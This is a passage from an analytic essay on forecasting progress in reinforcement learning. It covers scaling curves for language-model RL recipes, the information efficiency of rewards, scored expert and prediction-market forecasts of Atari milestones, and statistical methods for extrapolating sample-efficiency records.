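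A twofold extrapolation also does little to distinguish the sigmoid from the straight line. Suppose both pass through the sigmoid's midpoint with the same slope, and B is 1.92. At twice the midpoint's computation, the sigmoid reaches 79 percent of the possible gain and the straight line 83 percent. At four times, they reach 93 and 117 percent. Companies often scale up by much more than this. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3.

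The pass rate also covers only held-out problems similar to those used in training. Runs with small batches kept improving on these problems after they had stopped improving on other math tests. A curve fitted to results on one set of problems may therefore overstate how much the model will improve at anything else.

### Five recipes from 2025

Khatri and colleagues also re-ran four earlier training recipes on the same model and problems. With ScaleRL, these recipes form a short series covering about nine months.

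| Recipe | Published | Main features | Outcome of the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (GRPO) | January 2025 | compares answers to the same problem | unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours |
| DAPO | March 2025 | lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | lower ceiling than ScaleRL |
| Magistral | June 2025 | similar to DAPO, but writes answers and trains at the same time | lower ceiling than ScaleRL |
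| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | new loss function and higher numerical precision | stable, but lower ceiling than ScaleRL |
| ScaleRL | October 2025 | combines the best of these and other methods | ceiling of 0.61 |

ScaleRL combines existing methods. One of its most important parts, the loss function, comes from MiniMax-M1. GRPO and DAPO ignore a token in an update once its probability has changed too much, while MiniMax-M1's loss keeps the token and limits its weight. In separate tests, this change raised the performance ceiling by a large margin.

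The higher numerical precision also came from MiniMax-M1. One program generates the answers and another trains the model, and rounding makes them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so small errors matter. In a test on an earlier version of the recipe, using 32-bit numbers in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

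A gain of this kind has no doubling time. One could compare how much computation the two versions need to reach a score of 0.50, but the version with a ceiling of 0.52 never reaches 0.55, so the saving at that target is infinite. A compute-efficiency trend for these recipes would therefore depend on the chosen score even more than Dorner's trends do.

It is also hard to tell how much each part of the recipe contributes. Khatri and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the complete recipe and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within the 0.02 margin, including the one for the version without the higher precision. Most of the removals reduced efficiency instead. The higher precision seems to matter most when other parts of the recipe are unstable, just as the value of each of EfficientZero's additions depended on the others.

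The comparison probably favors ScaleRL, because its designers chose its features using the same model and problems, while the other teams developed their recipes for different models. Khatri and colleagues did give DAPO and MiniMax-M1 larger batches than ScaleRL, which may have offset some of this advantage. The order of the recipes is plausible, but five recipes from nine months are too few to establish a rate of progress.

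### How much a reward teaches

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning can keep improving language models with a reasonable amount of compute, because it provides so little information. In pretraining, a model learns from its prediction of every token in a text. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right.

If the chance of success is p, the result provides on average

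−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50 percent and only 0.08 bits when p is 1 percent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers long tasks that take more than a million tokens. Training on them gives less than one bit per million tokens, and the essay estimates that it yields about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. The figure would fall further as tasks become longer.

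*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out a second inefficiency. A model can read existing text in parallel but has to write its own answers one token at a time, which makes much poorer use of the hardware.

The size of the disadvantage depends on the task. In ScaleRL's standard version, an answer has at most 14,336 tokens, so a problem the model has even odds of solving gives about 70 times as much information per token as one that takes a million tokens. More importantly, bits are a poor measure of what a model gains. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75 percent as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If each answer took 10,000 tokens and provided one bit, while pretraining provided one bit per token, then reinforcement learning supplied a ten-thousandth as much information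 per unit of computation, and about four millionths as much in total. Its effect on the model's reasoning was much larger than that. Many of the bits in pretraining concern details such as the exact wording of a sentence, while a reward concerns whether the whole solution works.

If the amount of information per operation were low but constant, training would also require a lot of compute, but its returns wouldn't diminish faster. They would diminish faster if the amount kept falling during training, for example because the model moved on to longer tasks or already solved nearly all of its problems. Choosing problems of suitable difficulty can keep the model from solving nearly all of them. ScaleRL, for instance, permanently drops problems that the model solves at least 90 percent of the time.

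*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, uses published benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. These models can improve through more reinforcement learning or more computation when answering a question. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation at answering time takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Since 10,000 is the square of 100, a tenfold increase in training would help only about as much as a threefold increase in computation at answering time. Ord argues that the rapid gains so far were possible because companies started with very little reinforcement learning, and that similarly large increases in training will soon be impractical.

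Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. The second point is compatible with Ord's estimate, which describes how performance rises with computation for existing models. Even if the returns to computation are poor for each model, better models, methods and hardware can keep lowering the cost of a given result.

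### More of the same method, or the next one

Scaling curves are best suited to questions about a known method. If a researcher using Soft Actor-Critic on HalfCheetah with a replay ratio of 1 has twice as much computation next year, the fitted formula gives a best ratio of about 10 and a 2.4-fold reduction in steps. Another doubling would reduce steps by only a further 1.3-fold and require a ratio of about 40, well beyond the tested range. These predictions are useful for planning an experiment, but they can't be used to estimate how many steps next year's best algorithm will need.

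A curve fitted to one method does not predict the gains from changing that method. According to the fitted curve, no amount of extra computation would have taken the earlier recipe past its ceiling, but the numerical precision fix, a small software change, did. Likewise, a more accurate fit to Soft Actor-Critic's results would not have predicted BRO's performance.

Scaling experiments can still help assess new methods once they exist. All the main ingredients of ScaleRL were available before the complete recipe, and short runs were often enough to show which ones raised the ceiling or the efficiency. Some of the methods that will set records in the next year may already be published. Fitting curves to several of them would show which are likely to do well with more data or computation, but it would not reveal methods that nobody has tried.

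## Forecasts made in advance: surveys and prediction platforms

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about EfficientZero after its results were out, when it is easy to find reasons to have expected them. Forecasts recorded beforehand are a stricter test. Since 2016, AI researchers and users of prediction websites have made several such forecasts about Atari games. Their predicted dates tended to be too late for success with unlimited experience and too early for success with very little experience.

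### All Atari games

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey that 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences answered in May and June 2016. Each researcher estimated when a random selection of 32 tasks would become feasible. One task was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, even if it would choose not to.

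Thirty-eight researchers answered this question. About half of them gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Their median answers were 10 percent by 2021 and 50 percent by 2026. The others gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their median for 2026 was also 50 percent. For later dates, the first group's median was a 90 percent chance within 15 years, but the second group's was only 60 percent within 20 years.

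The forecast also depends on how one combines the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves, which gave even odds after 8.8 years, in early 2025. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, took the median of the curves' parameters instead and got late 2033 from the same survey.

Agent57 outscored the human tester on all 57 benchmark games in March 2020, less than four years after the survey. On April 1, Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, judged it more likely than not that the task was now feasible. The Atari 2600 has hundreds of games, but the benchmark's designers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list, so Grace thought a good lab could probably handle the rest within a year.

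Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's forecasts, disagreed and counted the task as unmet in February 2023. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also marks it as unmet, but describes the opponents as the best human Atari players, which is a much harder target.

If Grace is right, the task became feasible before the date by which the median researcher gave it a 10 percent chance. Well-calibrated forecasters should be surprised this way one time in ten, or on about three of the 32 tasks.

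The question also set no limit on how much experience an agent could use. Kapturowski and colleagues point out that Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames. The researchers therefore underestimated how soon agents would reach high scores, but this doesn't show that they underestimated progress in sample efficiency.

### A one-year forecast from 2019

Zhang and colleagues repeated the Atari question in the autumn of 2019, about half a year before Agent57. They asked when someone would achieve the task and make the result public, rather than when it would be feasible. Combined by their method, the answers now gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2024.

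Fifteen researchers also gave a probability for the coming year. The median was 10 percent, but the mean was 31 percent because a quarter of them answered 60 percent or more. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. If the event happens, the median forecast scores (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and the mean forecast scores 0.48.

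The same survey included Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult. The task was to beat the best human players at an annual competition. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would do this within the coming year was 50 percent, five times as high as for Atari. But the Atari task was achieved first, and nobody had achieved the Angry Birds task by mid-2022.

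### Half the games in 20 minutes

Another task from 2016 directly tested sample efficiency by requiring an agent to beat human novices on half of the Atari games "after only 20 minutes of training play time", again without game-specific knowledge. Twenty minutes is 18,000 steps, less than a fifth of the Atari 100k budget.

The survey included two more tasks of this kind. One was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The survey's estimates were about 50,000 games for the champion Lee Sedol and perhaps a hundred million for AlphaGo. The other task was to match a novice at a randomly chosen computer game after playing it for less than ten minutes, with training on other games allowed. The table gives the forecasts in years from 2016. The first three columns of figures are medians from the researchers who named years, and the fourth comes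 from the averaged curves.

| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50%, averaged curves | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Atari games, any amount of play | 5 | 10 | 15 | 8.8 | 38 |
| Half of Atari games, 20 minutes | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 33 |
| Go, as many games as a professional | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 17.6 | 42 |
| Random new game, under 10 minutes | 5 | 10 | 15 | 12.4 | 44 |

The researchers thus expected the 20-minute task to be met years before the all-Atari one, but Agent57 achieved the all-Atari task first. In February 2023, Levermore judged that none of the three tasks with limited experience had been met, although the median forecast date for the 20-minute task had already passed.

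It is hard to tell whether an agent could do this today, because papers seldom report scores after 18,000 steps and the standard human scores come from a tester, not novices. BBF gives a rough indication. In 2023, after 100,000 steps of training, it about matched DQN, which had beaten professional testers on 47 percent of games. Doing as well in 18,000 steps would take a 5.6-fold gain in data efficiency. At Dorner's average rate of one doubling every 13 months, that gain would have arrived in early 2026. Novices are easier to beat than testers, but progress on Atari 100k has been much slower than Dorner's rate.

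Later editions of the survey kept both Atari questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 participants and about 250 answers per task. That edition repeated every task from 2016, even if the organizers thought someone had already achieved it. Participants still expected the 20-minute task to become feasible within ten years.

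Between 2022 and 2023, the typical forecast for the 20-minute task moved 1.6 years earlier, and the one for the all-Atari task moved 0.4 years later. Neither change was statistically significant. Researchers had not brought forward their forecasts for the all-Atari task, even though Agent57 had arguably completed it three years earlier. Some may not have known about Agent57. The survey's method also could not place an achievement in the past, because its fitted curves start at the time of the survey.

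### The score for all 32 tasks

Levermore gave researchers' median forecasts from 2016 a Brier score of 0.21 across 32 tasks, 10 of which AI had achieved by February 2023. Making every forecast 1.5 times later or sooner would have worsened the score, so the forecasts were not clearly too early or too late overall.

The researchers' score of about 0.21 is less impressive than it seems, because a forecaster who gave every task the same probability of 10/32 (31 percent) would have matched it, although nobody could have known that probability in 2016. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks were closer, since randomly swapping their forecasts between tasks worsened the score to 0.31 in the one shuffle that Levermore tried.

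The score also depends on disputed judgments about whether tasks were met. Levermore's method gives the all-Atari task a forecast of 10 percent, which scores 0.01 if the task is unmet and 0.81 if Grace is right that it was met. Counting the task as met would raise the average by 0.8 / 32 = 0.025, to between 0.23 and 0.24. Making all 32 forecasts 1.2 times sooner raises the average to 0.24.

### Montezuma's Revenge on Metaculus

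Metaculus is a website where volunteers post probability forecasts. Several of its questions concern Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards.

Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) closed in August 2018 with a final estimate of June 2019. Three months later, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) announced an agent that beat the previous best average of 11,347 points. If this counts as competency, the 90 forecasters' estimate was only about seven months too late.

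Forecasters did worse on later records. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge*, the median forecast for January 2022 was about 81,000 points for agents without built-in knowledge of the game. The outcome was 43,800, below the middle half of the forecast distribution. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), 35 forecasters gave a median of 1.08 million for February 2023, about two years ahead. The outcome was again 43,800, so their median was about 25 times too high.

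That number was also the bottom of the scale on which people entered their forecasts for 2023, and presumably the record at the time, so a forecast of no change would have been right. The scale may have contributed to the error, because it was linear from 43,800 to 1.5 million, and a doubling of the record took up only 3 percent of its length. Forecasters did consider no change a real possibility, however. Metaculus gave them baseline scores of 168 and 156 on the two questions, where spreading probability evenly over the whole scale would score zero.

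The question closest to sample efficiency is Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a limit of 30 minutes. If this means playing time, it equals 27,000 steps. In December 2024, the median forecast was July 27, 2025, based on 58 forecasters. By May 2025, with 61 forecasters, it had moved to January 29, 2026. In October 2025, it was February 28, 2026, according to a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024).

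Between December and May, the median moved six months later, so the expected date came no closer. Many of the forecasts were probably out of date, because in May 2025 a quarter of the combined forecast's probability still fell before March 3, 2025, although the question had not resolved. The last median date has now passed as well. Atari 100k offers no evidence on whether an agent could meet the target, because its 26 games do not include Montezuma's Revenge.

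### Atari 100k on Manifold

On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that other users write. One question, *When will SOTA for Atari 100k pass human median and mean score*, covers all 57 Atari games instead of the usual 26. The same learning algorithm has to play every game, but it may use different settings for each.

In January 2025, the market had no recorded outcome. Its prices implied a 13 percent chance of success before 2023, 37 percent in 2023 and 15 percent in 2024, so 65 percent of the probability was on years that had already ended. Only about five people had traded, so the prices are weak evidence of what informed forecasters believed.

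The published records do not settle the question either, because EfficientZero's superhuman averages cover only the usual 26 games.

Few year-ahead forecasts of reinforcement learning benchmarks exist after 2022, and those that do tend to cover broader abilities. In April 2025, the Manifold market *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* gave a 39 percent chance that, before 2026, an AI trained on some video games would reach human level at a new type of game within an hour. The AI could use what it had learned from other games, so even a clear outcome would not test the trend for agents trained from scratch.

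### Slow progress or no attempt

A forecast that something will happen depends on whether it is possible and whether anyone will try. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone will make a serious attempt, and an 80 percent chance that such an attempt would succeed, the forecast is 40 percent. If nobody tries, the event doesn't happen, but this is no evidence against the 80 percent estimate.

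The 2016 survey asked about feasibility to try to spare respondents from also judging whether a lab would attempt the task. This makes the outcome harder to check, because the lack of a success may only mean that no lab was interested. Levermore counted a task as met only if someone had publicly achieved it, and acknowledged that this probably undercounts the feasible tasks.

For Angry Birds, it is hard to tell whether the surveyed researchers misjudged how much interest labs would take in the task or what the technology could do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task may have been feasible but that no large lab had put effort into it, since the competition mostly attracts academic groups with less computing power. The competition's organizers thought instead that deep learning was poorly suited to the game.

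A similar doubt applies to the unchanged record on Montezuma's Revenge. After Go-Explore reached high scores, researchers may have had little incentive to beat them. A commenter on Manifold's *Will AI be capable of completing The Legend of Zelda (NES)* noted that most people working on Super Mario Bros. seem to stop at the first level. For the 20-minute task and the 57-game market, someone may only need to run an existing agent on more games and publish the scores.

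Only the all-Atari forecasts clearly misjudged the speed of progress, because DeepMind attempted that task and succeeded earlier than forecast. It had enough compute to train on billions of frames, and the target was well known.

### How little eight forecasts can prove

The surveys and Metaculus provide eight forecasts that can be scored at least roughly. Four concern Montezuma's Revenge and two concern the same event, Agent57, so they amount to fewer than eight independent tests.

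More forecasters would make the median more precise but would not solve this, because each question would still have only one outcome. The existing medians are also imprecise. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the 2016 data, 18 researchers estimated when the all-Atari task would have a 50 percent chance of being achieved, and the middle half of their answers ran from 5 to 14 years away. With so few answers, that range is also roughly the 95 percent confidence interval for the median of all such researchers, so the headline date of 2026 could plausibly have been anywhere from 2021 to 2030.

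By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 47 independent questions to tell reliably whether events that forecasters call 50 percent likely happen half the time or 70 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran into the same limit with a larger set of milestones. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the survey's milestones would be achieved by January 2022, and two were. But if the forecasts were well calibrated, anywhere from one to seven could plausibly have been achieved, so the result could not show that the researchers had been too optimistic.

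## How to turn the record into a forecast for next year

A forecaster can extrapolate the published record instead of relying on judgment alone, but the result depends heavily on the method. For one Atari score, the same data give a yearly gain in sample efficiency of 1.2-fold or about 1,000-fold, depending on how one draws the trend line.

### One paper, four doubling times

Dorner fitted each Atari trend in three ways. The main method repeats the old record whenever a paper fails to beat it. The second uses only the papers that set a record. The third treats the record as a step function of time, constant between improvements, and fits an exponential to the whole function up to a chosen end date. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months.

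| Score to reach | All publications | Record-setting papers only | Staircase to November 2019 | Staircase to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

The rules roughly agree on the first three scores. For C51's score, they give yearly gains of 1.6, 1,024, 1.4 and 1.2.

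The record at that score changed only once in three years. C51 set it in July 2017, and Rainbow probably improved on it about two and a half months later. A line through these two points fits them exactly, so its doubling time is 1.2 months, from two doublings in two and a half months. The second rule leaves out the years that followed, when there was no new record.

The staircase rule counts them. If a record improves by H doublings after a months and then stays flat until month T, the best-fitting line rises by

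6 · H · a · (T − a) / T³

doublings per month. With H = 2.1 and a = 2.5, the doubling time is about 27 months if the data end in November 2019 and 46 if they end in August 2020, close to Dorner's figures. The record did not change between those dates. Waiting nine months was enough to lengthen the doubling time by two thirds.

The main rule falls in between, because it counts a period without progress only through the papers that appear in it.

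The staircase rule's weakness is that an isolated early result can dominate the fit. In pixel-based control, this rule usually gave the shortest doubling times because the series starts with a weak agent called D4PG. The rules also give different results on some state-based tasks. For a score of 2,000 on Humanoid, a simulated body with arms and legs, the doubling time is 4.2 months using only record-setting papers and 11.1 months using the staircase rule, or yearly gains of 7.2-fold and 2.1-fold respectively.

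For a forecast made today, the staircase up to today's date seems the best of the three, since the forecaster knows how long the record has stood. But a fitted line gives only one number, with no indication of how far off it might be.

### Farmer and Lafond's error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such extrapolations tend to be. They studied the cost of technologies such as transistors and solar panels, but the same mathematics applies to sample efficiency. Let y be the logarithm of efficiency, counted in doublings. Their model is a random walk with drift:

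y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + random shock,

where μ is the average yearly gain. An ordinary trend line treats a good year as a temporary deviation, after which progress returns to the line. In a random walk, a good year raises the starting point for every later year. The forecast therefore starts from the latest record and adds the average past gain for each year ahead.

That average depends only on the first and last values, since the yearly changes between them add up to the total. The changes in between determine s, their standard deviation. For a forecast h years ahead based on m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is

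s² · (h + h²/m).

The first term comes from the h future shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the true drift. The drift estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is s²/m. Over h years, an error in the yearly drift is multiplied by h, which multiplies its variance by h². Because s is also an estimate, the interval uses Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution.

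Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. For 53 technologies, they used six years of data at a time to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. A good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. When they allowed for this correlation, the formula matched the errors well.

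The test was easier than a real forecast in one way. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they had not improved significantly over their whole history. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The results are therefore better evidence about technologies that keep improving than about trends that stop.

A more elaborate model might not have done much better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation over time with Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

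### A forecast from three yearly gains

During the EfficientZero debate, Christiano guessed that sample efficiency on Atari had risen 4-fold, 2-fold and 4-fold in successive years. These gains are 2, 1 and 2 doublings, an average of 1.67 per year, so the central forecast for the next year is a gain of 2^1.67 = 3.2-fold.

The standard deviation of the three gains is 0.58 doublings. For one year ahead with m = 3, the formula gives an error of 0.58 × √(1 + 1/3) = 0.67 doublings. An 80 percent interval from a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom extends 1.89 times that error, or 1.26 doublings, on each side. The interval runs from 0.41 to 2.92 doublings, or 1.3-fold to 7.6-fold.

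Suppose EfficientZero's gain was really tenfold, which the published scores do not rule out.

| Past gains | Central forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 4 | 3.2-fold | 1.3 to 7.6 |
| 4, 2, 10 | 4.3-fold | 0.7 to 25 |

One better result raises the top of the interval from 7.6 to 25 but also lowers the bottom from 1.3 to 0.7. An unexpectedly high or low result increases the formula's estimate of how much yearly gains vary, so even a high one makes a bad year look more likely.

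More data would narrow the first interval only up to a limit. Ten yearly gains with the same average and spread would give an interval from 1.8 to 5.7. Even with unlimited data, it would run from 1.9 to 5.3, because next year's gain would still vary around the average.

Three gains are also too few to measure the spread. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the average squared error requires more than three, because with three the expected value is infinite. They also found that technologies that improve faster have more variable gains. For a technology that improves 3.2-fold per year, their fitted line predicts a standard deviation of about 1.3 doublings, more than twice the 0.58 in Christiano's series. This is a rough extrapolation, since no technology in their data improved that fast, but it suggests that Christiano's gains of 4-fold, 2-fold and 4-fold vary less than is normal for such a series.

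### Years without a new record

The lower end of the second interval, a gain of 0.7, is impossible because it would mean that the best published agent needs more experience than the previous year's best, and a record cannot get worse. The random walk suits Farmer and Lafond's data better because the cost of a chemical can rise.

Agents released after EfficientZero needed about as many steps as it did to match its score until EfficientZero V2, which probably needed 1.24 to 2 times fewer. Taking the gain as 1.5 for that year and 1 for the other four years since EfficientZero gives the yearly gains 4, 2, 4, 1, 1, 1.5, 1, 1. The table shows what the random walk would have predicted each year from the gains up to then.

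| Year to November | Central forecast | 80% interval | Chance of no gain, jump model | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.2 | 1.3 to 7.6 | 20% | 1 |
| 2023 | 2.4 | 0.7 to 8.0 | 33% | about 1 |
| 2024 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.4 | 43% | about 1.5 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 0.7 to 5.2 | 38% | 1 |
| 2026 | 1.7 | 0.7 to 4.6 | 44% | 1 |
| 2027 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 4.1 | 50% | – |

Four of the five outcomes fell within their 80 percent intervals, as expected. But all five were below the central forecast, and a forecast of no change would have been right or nearly right four times.

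The fifth column comes from a jump model, which estimates the chance of a measurable gain and draws the size of any gain from past gains. If k of the past n years had no gain, a simple estimate of the chance that the next year has none is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from being 0 or 100 percent after a short run of similar years. In 2021, after three years with gains, the formula would have given a 20 percent chance of no gain.

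For 2027, the jump model gives a 50 percent chance of no gain, 12.5 percent each for gains of 1.5-fold and 2-fold, and 25 percent for 4-fold. The average gain is 0.7 doublings, the same as in the random walk. But the random walk puts about a quarter of its probability on a fall, which cannot happen, and gives no extra weight to the possibility of no gain at all.

The estimated chance of a year without a record also depends on how far back one looks. Only two papers raised the interquartile mean record on Atari 100k in the 61 months after EfficientZero, a rate of about 0.4 per year. If records arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. This estimate counts even BBF's tiny improvement as a record, so the chance of no useful gain is higher.

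*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) also separates the timing of records from their size. Speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, has much longer series of records than machine learning. The model's forecasts eight weeks ahead had an error of 3.17 percent, compared with 3.99 percent for predicting no change. The improvement is statistically clear but modest, and predicting no change is hard to beat over short periods.

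They then applied a similar model to 435 machine learning benchmarks scored by error rates. Predicting the size of the latest improvement from earlier ones reduced the average error from 16.9 to 10.6 percent. This gain is much larger than the previous one, but the two aren't directly comparable, because here they tested only cases in which an improvement had occurred, so a forecast of no change was always wrong. The result supports their model of the size of improvements but doesn't test whether they can predict the timing.

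### How often large jumps happen

A jump model that only draws from past gains can never predict a jump larger than any of them. Erdil and Sevilla's results suggest how much probability to reserve for one. In their model, the typical size of the nth improvement is roughly proportional to n^(−0.57), so the tenth is typically about a quarter as large as the first. Actual sizes vary widely, and about one improvement in 50 is ten times larger than expected.

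"Ten times larger" here refers to the size of the step on their logarithmic scale, not to a tenfold gain. It is unknown whether the spread seen in error rates also holds for sample efficiency. If it did, and the typical record brought half a doubling (1.4-fold), a step ten times larger would be five doublings (32-fold), and about one record in ten would bring two doublings or more.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers a wider range of history, from ship sizes to explosives. Nuclear weapons increased the energy per weight of explosive by roughly as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. AlexNet's jump in image recognition was worth less than ten years of earlier progress, and the best chess programs made no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

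Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 12 (32 percent) had at least one jump that clearly broke with the earlier trend and equaled over a century of progress at the previous rate. Such jumps made up 1.4 percent of new data points and 14 percent of all progress. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound.

A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives another reason to expect a lower rate of discontinuities for any single technology. Broad categories such as robotics contain many technologies, and a jump in one of them is enough for the whole category to count as discontinuous.

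These base rates are for much larger jumps than a one-year Atari forecast normally has to consider. At a doubling time of 13 months, even ten years of progress is a 600-fold gain. EfficientZero's gain was worth at most about seven years of trend. Ruling out "discontinuities" on AI Impacts' definition therefore excludes almost nothing that could plausibly happen on Atari, so a forecaster should look to the record of smaller jumps.

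### Removing one result at a time

Leave-one-out tests show how much a forecast depends on a single result. The forecaster removes one record-setting result, works out which results would then have been records, and refits the trend. Repeating this for every record gives a range of trends.

A dispute about language models illustrates the test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate of how fast the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls. For each of several ability levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The median reduction was 16-fold per year and a weighted average was 57-fold, but one line fell about 30,000-fold per year.

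A critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Both used a lot of compute for their ability, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison. Scher removed them and got a weighted average of 44-fold, with the median still at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely.

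The leave-one-out tests show that no single model explained the fast overall pace, but that a trend line through only three models is useless for forecasting. At one ability level with six record-setting models, removing any one of them left the estimated yearly reduction between 8-fold and 13-fold. At another level with only three, the estimate ranged from 1.15-fold to 10 million-fold.

The time between results matters as much as the number of results. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training computation. If that pace continued for a year, the computation needed to match Grok 4 would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

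A large sample does not remove the uncertainty either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95 percent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly efficiency gain of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. With updated data for the same study, Epoch AI gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its main estimate against direct comparisons of individual models, which give gains of 2-fold to 400-fold per year.

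On Atari 100k, removing EfficientZero from the record would erase the jump of 2021. Several later agents would have raised the record in smaller steps, and BBF would have brought it to about EfficientZero's level in 2023. The average yearly gain since 2019 would stay the same, because it depends only on the first and last records, and EfficientZero V2 would still hold the record today. Without EfficientZero V2, there would have been almost no gain since 2021, so this less famous paper matters more for a forecast based on the last five years.

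This is only a statistical exercise, since EfficientZero V2 builds on EfficientZero and would hardly exist without it.

### The least an agent has to see

An agent trained from scratch must encounter a reward before it can learn from it, which sets a minimum number of training steps. If the agent takes 20,000 steps on average to reach its first reward, better use of stored experience cannot teach it to collect that reward much sooner. Better exploration can lower this minimum but not eliminate it.

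One can include a floor by applying the exponential trend only to the experience above it:

S(t) = F + (S₀ − F) · 2^(−t/T),

where S₀ is the number of steps needed today, F the floor and T the doubling time. Suppose an agent needs 60,000 steps today and T is 13 months. Without a floor, it would need 1.9 times fewer steps in a year. With a floor of 5,000 steps, about five and a half minutes of play, the gain would be 1.8-fold, and with a floor of 30,000 steps only 1.3-fold.

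Nobody knows the least amount of play an agent needs to learn the Atari 100k games. A minimum of a few minutes would hardly affect next year's forecast, but a minimum of half an hour would already explain part of the slowdown. This uncertainty is a reason to shift the forecast towards smaller gains.

Erdil and Sevilla looked for signs of such limits by measuring how fast improvements shrink. If the size of the nth improvement is proportional to n^β, the improvements add up to a finite total when β is below −1, so the record approaches a floor, but they can add up without limit when β is −1 or higher. They estimated β at about −0.93 for speedruns, which is near the boundary, and about −0.5 for machine learning benchmarks, which gives no sign of a floor. But an error rate must have a floor, so this shows only that the benchmarks were still far from their floors in 2021.

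In classical computer science, many limits on algorithms have been proved. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a survey of 113 problems, such as sorting, in which about half had seen little improvement. Related work found that about half of the problems already had algorithms that cannot be improved by more than a constant factor for large inputs. Deep reinforcement learning has no comparable proofs for Atari games, so when progress stalls, researchers cannot tell whether it has reached a limit or only paused.

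### A procedure for a year-ahead forecast

The following steps combine these methods.

1. Fix the question. Name the benchmark, the target score, the average, the unit and the closing date, and say whether pretrained models count. Require several training runs, so that one lucky run cannot decide the outcome.
2. List every record with its date, using the same average throughout. If the current record rests on few runs, assume that it is somewhat too high.
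3. Estimate the chance of no gain from both the full history and the last few years. Adjust it if researchers are known to be working on the benchmark or leaving it.
4. Choose a distribution of sizes for a new record, with more weight on recent gains and a small chance of something much larger.
5. Compare the result with the random walk, repeat it without each important record, and check that it stays above any plausible floor.
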